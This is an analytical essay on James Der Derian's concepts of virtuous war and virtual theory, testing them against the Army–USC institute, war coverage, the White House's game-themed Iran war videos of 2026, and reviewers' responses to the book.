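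The Army supplied money, and the studios supplied people and a way of telling stories. Hollywood benefited too, since by Hill's count more than fifty films, including *Avatar* and *Blade Runner 2049*, have used the institute's inventions.

The arrangement has lasted beyond the first contract, which the Army followed with another for $100 million in 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Record Research Grant for USC*. USC ICT's *USC Institute for Creative Technologies Receives New 5 Year Contract* (2024) announced the current contract, which began in September 2024 and is worth $181.3 million over five years, with an option that could double it. That is about $36 million a year, four times the original rate without adjusting for inflation, but still a very small share of a military budget of hundreds of billions.

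The institute's recent work serves both soldiers and veterans. In 2025 it was developing artificial intelligence for the Army that adapts lessons to each soldier, helps with military writing and supports cyber defence, according to USC ICT's *The Defense Post Spotlights ICT Research* (2025). The contract-data site HigherGov records that the Army also ordered support that year for its systems for training soldiers to prevent sexual harassment and assault. In October 2026, Bathurst's *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had approved Sidekick, a chatbot that grew out of the institute's research and helps veterans find health care, housing and benefits.

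An order that the Army placed with USC in February 2026 is a better example for Der Derian than a chatbot about housing benefits, which is hard to see as a way of making war look bloodless. The order was for simulations of aided target recognition, in which software helps people pick out targets. This is research for use in combat, under the same kind of contract that funds the institute's training work. But the award was only $91,652, according to Govly's *USC Delivery Order for Aided Target Recognition Modeling and Simulation*, and nothing in it involves a film studio.

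Lindheim's memoir also bears on Lynch's complaint that Der Derian neglects deliberate human effort. Der Derian wrote that "networks rather than agents" enable virtual innovation. In Lindheim's account, a few identifiable people had an idea on a freeway, pitched it at the Pentagon and found the money.

### News that contradicts the official account

The institute's founders came from the Army, the universities and the studios, and no news organization was involved. Der Derian relied mainly on pictures to support the "media" part of MIME-NET. During the Gulf War, television showed footage from cameras in the noses of smart bombs. Lynch writes that this footage merged the imagery of news and video games and hid the thousands of dead.

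Footage from the cameras used to steer bombs is probably the best support for the claim that the representation and execution of war have merged. An operator used the picture to guide the bomb, and the evening news then showed the same picture. It stopped when the bomb hit, so viewers never saw what happened to the people below.

Lynch objects that journalists did more than pass such material on. He argues that their credulity helped bring about the Iraq war, but that journalists also exposed the claims that had sold it. Messer more bluntly calls Der Derian's treatment of the media a "massive oversimplification" and points out that many outlets, some of them government-owned, don't simply repeat the military's version.

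Entertainment companies were wary too, at least in public. In November 2001 Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, met about four dozen media executives in Beverly Hills and asked for help presenting the war on terror as a fight against evil. Andersen and Mirrlees report that Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, said the content of films and programmes was "not on the table", and that Robert Iger of Disney ruled out a propaganda effort backed by the administration. Valenti had been on stage when the Army and USC announced their institute two years earlier, so he evidently saw a difference between helping to train soldiers and taking direction on films. Andersen and Mirrlees think the meeting strengthened the links anyway, and they list several war-themed films that the Pentagon's Entertainment Liaison Office supported in the following years, including *Transformers*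 (2007) and *Iron Man* (2008).

Der Derian can partly answer the charge that he treats the network as uniform. He found quarrels throughout the armed services and still counted the services as part of the network, so he could allow for quarrels among editors. A hostile news programme may also use the Pentagon's footage of a strike because it has no other pictures.

But Der Derian himself depended on independent reporting. He took NATO's embarrassing explanation of the Chinese embassy bombing from the *New York Times* and compiled his estimate of the Iraqi dead from news reports. If the press can supply the evidence against virtuous war, he needs to explain when it does so and when it doesn't. Otherwise the concept would fit both a docile press and a critical one, and we could learn little from either about whether the concept is true.

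### The White House videos of March 2026

We can also test the concept on a newer case, which Der Derian couldn't have chosen to suit it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The following Wednesday the White House posted a minute-long video that opened with a scene from the shooting game Call of Duty and went on to real strikes. ABC News (2026) noted that the video didn't tell viewers which footage was which. According to Ynetnews' *Why is Call of Duty in a real Iran strike video?*, the opening came from a feature that rewards a player for killing thirty opponents without dying, and a points counter appeared each time a real strike hit its target.

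More posts followed. Murray (2026), in *Master Chief actor condemns use of character in White House's Iran war*, counted six that Friday that used clips from entertainment or sport. Axios' *The gamification of war* described one montage that combined footage of the bombing with clips from *Top Gun*, *Iron Man* and *Braveheart* and ended with the words "Flawless victory" from the game *Mortal Kombat*.

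On 12 March the game was Wii Sports, a cheerful Nintendo title. *The Trump White House's Vision of War as Nihilist Entertainment* (Schwartz, 2026) describes cartoon figures bowling and playing golf. After each success came black-and-white footage of a real explosion, with the game's "Hole in one!" call playing over it. Six American service members died the same day when a refuelling plane crashed.

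Landers (2026), in *White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war*, reported more than 64 million views on X for one film montage in two weeks, and more than 50 million for the Call of Duty video before it was removed. The White House told her the videos were a modern way to reach younger audiences. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said the "legacy media" wanted an apology for the military's success and wouldn't get one. Steven Cheung, the communications director, spoke of "our banger videos". When the singer Kesha complained about the use of her song, he replied that complaints only brought the videos more views.

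Other performers besides Kesha objected. Ben Stiller, whose film *Tropic Thunder* appeared in one video, and Steve Downes, who voices the hero of the game Halo, said the White House had used their work without permission and asked it to remove the material. Downes called the result "disgusting and juvenile war porn". The National Football League and Major League Baseball declined to comment, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic.

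Veterans objected for other reasons. Joe Buccino, a retired colonel and former Central Command spokesman, called the posts "almost obscene" beside the actual suffering, in a Washington Post report that also ran in the Daily Herald as *In Trump’s war messaging, veterans see something new — and disturbing*. Joey Coon, who served in Iraq, feared they would distance the public emotionally from the suffering. "If war is a game, then it's pretty easy to press start," he said, which is close to Der Derian's own worry.

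The scholars who commented on the videos did not mention Der Derian. Roger Stahl, who studies propaganda and popular culture, told Landers the footage showed no human beings and no hint that anyone was suffering. Melanie Garson of University College London spoke of a "military-entertainment complex" in Forces News' *Trump's use of gameplay footage to promote Iran war undermines troops*.

The resemblance to MIME-NET is still obvious. War and entertainment appeared on the same screen, and the government encouraged viewers to keep score. The Pentagon had supported *Iron Man*, and the White House later used the film to advertise a war.

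But the videos merge entertainment with how war is represented, not with how it is fought. The editors added the jokes after the bombs had fallen, and no pilot used a points counter to choose a target. Forces News describes a closer match in Ukraine, where drone teams earn points under an official bonus scheme and spend them on equipment in an online marketplace. The scheme affects who gets which weapons, and so how the war goes. It doesn't need Hollywood, though, and Ukraine is defending its own territory, unlike the distant and comfortable power Der Derian describes.

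The videos also fit badly with the idea of a cooperating network. It was unclear at first whether Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, or its owner, Microsoft, had authorized the clip. Stiller and Downes plainly hadn't agreed to anything. The leagues' silence could mean consent or reluctance to quarrel with the president. In Der Derian's day the Army had to build an institute to get Hollywood's help. The White House may not have needed anyone's cooperation, because a social media manager can now make something presentable in half an hour, as the researcher Craig Silverman said in The Irish Times' *Call of Duty and Top Gun memes* (2026).

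The games industry also shows signs of internal conflict. Chance Glasco, one of the original developers of Call of Duty, says that Activision once pressed his studio to make a game about Iran attacking Israel, but that most of the developers were disgusted and the idea went no further. PCGamesN's *Former Infinity Ward dev recalls "awkward pressure" for Call of Duty* gives only his side. If he is right, Der Derian's account roughly fits the publisher's behavior but not that of its employees.

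The press didn't go along with the White House either. On 8 March the *Washington Post* and other outlets reported on a video of an American Tomahawk missile striking near an Iranian elementary school where dozens of children had died. The next day the White House posted a missile video set to Nelly's "Here Comes the Boom". Axios reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found that American forces hit a girls' school by mistake, reportedly killing 168 children. This supports Lynch, because the press covered the deaths that the White House left out of its videos.

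There is also little sign that the videos captivated the public. In a poll that Landers cited, 56 per cent of Americans opposed the military action. The 64 million views came from people who were appalled as well as people who cheered, as Cheung had admitted. The videos may have made some young men keener on the war, but showing that would require comparing people who saw them with similar people who didn't.

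The word "virtuous" fits least well. Schwartz observed that the clips never explain what the war is for, unlike Frank Capra's *Why We Fight* films of the Second World War. Kelly's defence of the clips mentioned missiles, factories and nuclear ambitions but no humanitarian aim. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said earlier in the year that he wanted "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", whereas in Kosovo lawyers reviewed NATO's targets. In Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026), the historian Susan Carruthers said that television in 1991 gave the illusion of a "bloodless clinical endeavor", but that now there was "gleefulness" about taking human life.

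Officials still used some moral language. President Trump called the killing of Iran's supreme leader "Justice for the people of Iran", and another White House spokeswoman spoke of a "noble mission". Garson recalled official talk of a just war to liberate the Iranians, which she thought the videos undermined. Liberation was at most one of the administration's reasons for the war. The Reuters reporters Coster and Reid noted that the administration gave several, some of them contradictory.

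Low losses may tempt a country further into war even when its leaders make little effort to look virtuous. Thirteen American service members had died by the time of Landers's report. Jim White, an Army veteran whose daughter was severely injured in Afghanistan, told Landers that he found the low death toll more dangerous than the videos, because such an easy war tempts people to take it further than they should.

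## Virtual theory and the reviewers' verdicts

Der Derian's two main concepts depend on the claim that films, wargames and news reports help to produce the wars they seem only to depict. He tried to explain how they do this with "virtual theory", his term for an approach to international relations that studies the role of media and simulation in producing events. Most reviewers preferred the accounts of his travels to the theory.

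### A slump that hasn't happened yet

The word "virtual" in the theory comes from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who used it for things that are real but not yet actual. He took the idea from Marcel Proust's description of memories as "real without being actual". A memory can make someone cry today even though the event is long over. Deleuze added that what becomes actual need not resemble what came before it, so a seed that contains the plan of a tree is too predictable an example. Der Derian agreed, at least for a world full of media, and suggested looking for examples in a newspaper instead.

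He chose the *New York Times* of 30 August 1998, in which the economist Paul Krugman warned that the financial crisis in Asia and Russia could grow into a global slump if businesses gave in to "self-fulfilling pessimism". Lawrence Eagleburger, a former secretary of state, said that there was so much talk of a weakened President Clinton that it might come true. Firms that expect a slump stop investing, their suppliers lose orders, and the slump arrives. Similarly, if foreign leaders hear that a president is weak, they concede less to him, which weakens him further. Neither the slump nor the failed presidency had happened yet, but talk of them could already change what people did.

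The idea is clear but not new. The sociologist Robert Merton had described the "self-fulfilling prophecy" fifty years earlier, and Krugman and Eagleburger both saw the danger without Deleuze's help. Der Derian's third example, from the same newspaper, is weaker. Thousands of people believed that an unconscious girl in Massachusetts had miraculous healing powers. Their belief had the real effect of bringing pilgrims to her, but it didn't give her the powers.

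The first two prophecies also failed. No global slump followed, the American economy kept growing for more than two years, and seven months later Clinton led NATO into the war over Kosovo. Warnings like Krugman's may have helped to prevent the slump, since the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times that autumn, but in that case virtual theory explains a slump and its absence equally well.

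Der Derian took parts of his theory from three other writers. Walter Benjamin, a German critic of the interwar years, gave him the idea that mass-produced images put a society into a kind of dream, from which criticism has to wake it. Jean Baudrillard gave him the idea that copies can come before originals, so that people accept as real whatever a machine can reproduce, and Paul Virilio the idea that speed is the essence of war.

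He also relied on the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who held that physics describes our knowledge of particles rather than particles in themselves. Der Derian concluded that scholars who describe a war also take part in it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from physics, because particles don't react to what is written about them. People change their plans because of what they read, and that is enough to support his conclusion.

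### The case against realism and constructivism

In international relations theory, realism is the view that states compete for power and security because no government stands above them. Der Derian accused realists of treating this anarchy, human nature and the state as fixed facts, and of claiming that they merely describe a world their theories help to reproduce. He also thought their focus on territory and weapons left them unable to understand the power of speed and images.

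The war in Iraq complicates this criticism, as he partly admitted. In a 2004 essay, *9/11 and Its Consequences for the Discipline*, he noted that the realists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt publicly opposed the invasion, while liberals who favoured humanitarian intervention, including Michael Ignatieff, did not. So realism, which he considered out of date, gave what he thought was the right advice about the largest of the virtuous wars. Realists could reach that advice without an account of simulation, by asking whether the war served the national interest and whether its means suited its ends. Virtual theory may still better explain why so many other people expected the war to be easy.

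Constructivism is the view that states' interests, identities and even rivalries come from shared ideas and practices. Der Derian stood much closer to this view, and other scholars counted him as a constructivist. He complained that it had absorbed every neighbouring approach, like the monster in the 1950s film *The Blob*, and had lost its history and politics in the process. He traced the name back to Russian artists of the early 1920s, who wanted to build a new world out of new technology.

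Der Derian's best objection to constructivism is ethical. If people construct the world they live in, he asked, why do they keep reproducing so much of its violence? Constructivists can't answer, as a realist might, that the world is simply like that. But the question is just as hard for virtual theory, and Der Derian didn't answer it either. He gave three reasons for writing a critical history of constructivism and said the history itself would require another article.

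### Description instead of causes

Der Derian summarizes virtual theory as "thin on explanation and thick on description", a line Paul Kirby quotes in his essay from The Disorder of Things. Kirby also published a version of the essay as a journal review, *Damage, unincorporated*. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularized the term "thick description", which means recording both what people do and what it means to them, so that a reader can tell a wink from a twitch. Der Derian said he was more interested in consequences than in causes, and more in why an event "goes – or fails to go – critical and global" than in how a problem is solved.

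The last of these, why one local crisis spreads around the world while another fades away, is a causal question. Answering it requires some comparison of the two, however thick the description of the crisis that spread.

The 2004 essay applies the theory to the Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy. Der Derian noticed that its opening paragraph begins with America's "unprecedented – and unequaled" strength and ends by promising a "balance of power that favors freedom". He used the classical definition of the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, in which a balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to dictate to the others. The strategy therefore used the phrase to mean nearly the opposite. The criticism is sharp, but a careful reader who knew diplomatic history could have made it without virtual theory.

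Der Derian rejected positivism, the view that social science should test its claims against facts that exist independently of the theory, so he might have refused to consider what would count as evidence against virtual theory. He also denied that the theory disputes the existence of reality. But he wrote that new technologies "create the effects of reality" and that a picture of a starving child drew troops into Somalia. These are causal claims, and evidence can count against them.

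One test would be to collect many public warnings of slumps or wars and see how often the event followed, and whether people changed their behavior after the warnings or had already begun to. Another would be to check whether conflicts that armies rehearse are more likely to break out than similar ones they don't rehearse. That comparison would have to account for planners' tendency to rehearse wars they already think likely. If neither warnings nor rehearsals made a difference, the general claim would be hard to defend.

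The historian of military science Antoine Bousquet offered some evidence of this kind in *damage reincorporated* (2011), a reply in The Disorder of Things to Kirby, who had reviewed Bousquet's book alongside Der Derian's. He thought Der Derian's language suggested that war's effects had irreversibly disappeared from public view. This had seemed apt after 1991, but since then Al-Jazeera and the internet had broken the hold of the American networks, and WikiLeaks had released "Collateral Murder", a video of an American helicopter crew killing people in Baghdad. Being filmed through a gunsight camera did not make the footage less chilling.

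Bousquet also cited reports from 2008 that drone pilots were suffering from war stress, partly because they saw the results of their strikes in more detail than a pilot bombing from 15,000 feet. This counts against the idea that a screen always puts distance between killer and victim. The pilots' distress doesn't show that they took responsibility for what they did, since a person can be distressed by an act and still blame someone else for ordering it.

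The theory is harder to test as a whole. In 2004 Der Derian listed fourteen things to which it is particularly sensitive, including accidents, feedback, white noise, paradoxes and dreams. The list is so broad that it is difficult to imagine an event that would contradict the theory.

### What changed in the second edition

The jacket of the 2001 edition described the book as "the first book to offer a virtual theory" of the future of war and peace, according to the text on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site. The bookseller eCampus's description of the 2009 edition keeps much of the sentence but has "a long history" instead.

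Der Derian had removed the chapter that was meant to elaborate the theory. Messer reports his explanation in the new preface that it was "too much for readers preferring a travelogue". He also revised the introduction and added four chapters, in which he tried to salvage whatever in virtual theory was "worthy of the global events" before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These are evidently the last four chapters, which follow the one on Kosovo and fill more than ninety pages. Three of them cover the aftermath of the attacks, global media in an age of "infoterror", and "the desert of the real and the simulacra of war".

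The other new chapter, the ninth, seems to replace the theory chapter that the book had just lost. It is a short restatement of virtual theory, 22 pages long and tied to recent events, whereas the lost chapter was a longer attempt to build a theory for the whole discipline. Routledge's web page calls the new chapter "A Virtual Theory for the Global Accident", but Kirby and the table of contents with page numbers both give "A virtual theory of the global event". Routledge's version may have been a working title. It suits Der Derian's interest in Virilio, who predicted a "global accident" brought on by speed, and in disasters like Chernobyl, where small failures combine in a complex system.

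The restatement also reversed the theory's purpose, from changing the world to only understanding it. In 2004 Der Derian had called it "instrumented for intervention rather than interpretation", but in the 2009 version it "seeks to interrogate and interpret rather than intervene or explain". He may have turned against the word "intervention" because of the Iraq war.

### How reviewers received the first edition

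*Publishers Weekly* called the book "eye-opening, entertaining and sobering" in 2001 and said it made an important contribution to political, media and social studies. It expected the book to attract a lot of attention among academics, but thought that the theoretical approach and "dense writing" would make it too difficult for general readers. The review mistakenly says that Iran, rather than Iraq, invaded Kuwait.

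Routledge quotes this review on its page for the second edition but stops just before the criticism. It also quotes single sentences from other reviews. *New Political Science* said that Der Derian had succeeded in mapping a newly digitised world, and *Political Affairs* congratulated him for pointing out that virtual wars are far from virtuous. *Proceedings*, probably the US Naval Institute's magazine, called the book important and relevant to the administration's struggle to transform and pay for its armed forces. If so, this would be the most interesting of the three verdicts, because the professional readers he was criticising found the book useful. But Routledge chose these sentences to sell the book, and it may have left out criticism from these reviews too, as it did with the one in *Publishers Weekly*.

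A fifth line of praise, credited to *TechDirections*, is almost identical to the jacket's sentence about "the first book to offer a 'virtual theory'". Most of that sentence had already appeared in Der Derian's 2000 article, where he wrote that such a theory was needed. Either the magazine copied the jacket or someone credited the wrong source, so the line isn't evidence that anyone outside the publishing house admired the theory.

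### The second edition and its critics

Reviewers writing in 2009 or later could judge the book against two long wars. Lynch called it influential and thought reading it would better equip anyone who wanted to challenge the media's account of war. His objections concerned technological determinism and the independence of journalists, not the theory or the style.

Kirby was the most sympathetic to the book's form. He described a deliberate montage of travel writing, personal history, political criticism and an introduction to French theory, with long interview transcripts and photographs. Der Derian admits where his recorder failed or where he lost notes written on a cocktail napkin. Kirby thought this gave a stranger and more composite picture than the other two books in his review, which stayed close to the battlefield as American soldiers and generals saw it, and that most of the decade-old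 text stood up extremely well. But he found the book's questions "generally left hanging", including what follows when one side is vastly stronger and whether one can reliably speak of revolutions in military affairs.

Messer was less patient. He enjoyed the book and thought some of the prose beautiful, but found that it offered neither a coherent alternative to existing theories nor any serious scholarly advance. He would have cut the passages on Der Derian's belief in UFOs and on his part in a protest at an academic conference. He also wondered whether the book had become dated, since satellite navigation was now standard in many cars. He advised readers to skip the book and find the 2000 article, which sets out its argument in eighteen pages.

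*Publishers Weekly* found the book too theoretical for the public, while Messer found it too light for scholars. The removal of the theory chapter explains some of the difference. But Messer also noticed that the journalistic passages read easily and the philosophical ones were much denser, so both reviewers probably had trouble with the same pages. Messer's advice about the article is sound for anyone who wants the definitions and the argument with other theories, but a reader who follows it would miss the interviews and the scenes at the exercises, which contain most of the evidence.

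Messer also accused Der Derian of stereotyping soldiers, who he said appear in sunglasses and give the answers the public affairs office would want. Messer added that their superiors had probably briefed them, which Der Derian doesn't mention. Lynch also noticed the mirrored sunglasses, along with comparisons to Arnold Schwarzenegger and RoboCop, but didn't object to them.

The charge is fair for those sketches but not for all of Der Derian's work. He reported on the quarrels between the "mud soldiers" and the enthusiasts for virtual war, and he found soldiers willing to discuss the French theory he carried in his pocket. His 2004 essay describes a conference just after the invasion of Iraq, where he criticised the links between the military and the media. One officer warned him to leave by another door because a friend wanted "a piece of" him. Those who apologised to him afterwards included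 an instructor from the same base, Fort Bragg. Der Derian was angrier with the academics who had kept quiet.

### Der Derian's replies

Der Derian had answered some of these complaints in advance. He wrote in the second edition that he wanted to "intrigue rather than instruct", and he avoided definitions because he thought they closed debate. In *War as Game* he had already declined to justify his position "by theoretical arguments" and offered "a descriptive account" instead. He traced "theory" to a Greek root that contains the idea of a journey to see a spectacle, so a travelogue could count as theory in the oldest sense.

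These replies work well for a travel book, but less well for an approach he also presented as an alternative to realism and liberalism, because readers can't choose between theories if he won't state the claims of his own. He also didn't always follow his own rule about definitions. Near the end of the first edition he called virtuous war "indefinable", although he had defined it quite clearly in the opening pages.

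Der Derian defended his methods more fully in E-International Relations' *James Der Derian* (2016), an interview recorded at the University of Sydney's third symposium on quantum physics and world politics. He called himself a "critical pluralist" and said that too much method overpowers a text. He also no longer assumed that critical theory leads to good politics. He pointed out that the Israeli army had tried to use Deleuze's concepts in its strategic thinking, and that some people in the American military had told him they were the real critical thinkers because they brought in outsiders to help them understand other cultures.

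In the same interview he said that virtual theory had been quantum theory in disguise. He had wanted to avoid a taboo against non-physicists using such ideas, so he "dressed it up" as a theory of international relations, "not very successfully". He may have meant that either the disguise or the theory failed. The 2000 article openly appeals to quantum theory and quotes Heisenberg at length.

By 2016 he had dropped it and said he believed global media had produced "very real quantum effects". That claim is harder to defend than anything in virtual theory, because frightened investors and a fast connection are enough to explain how a rumour in one country starts a panic in another.
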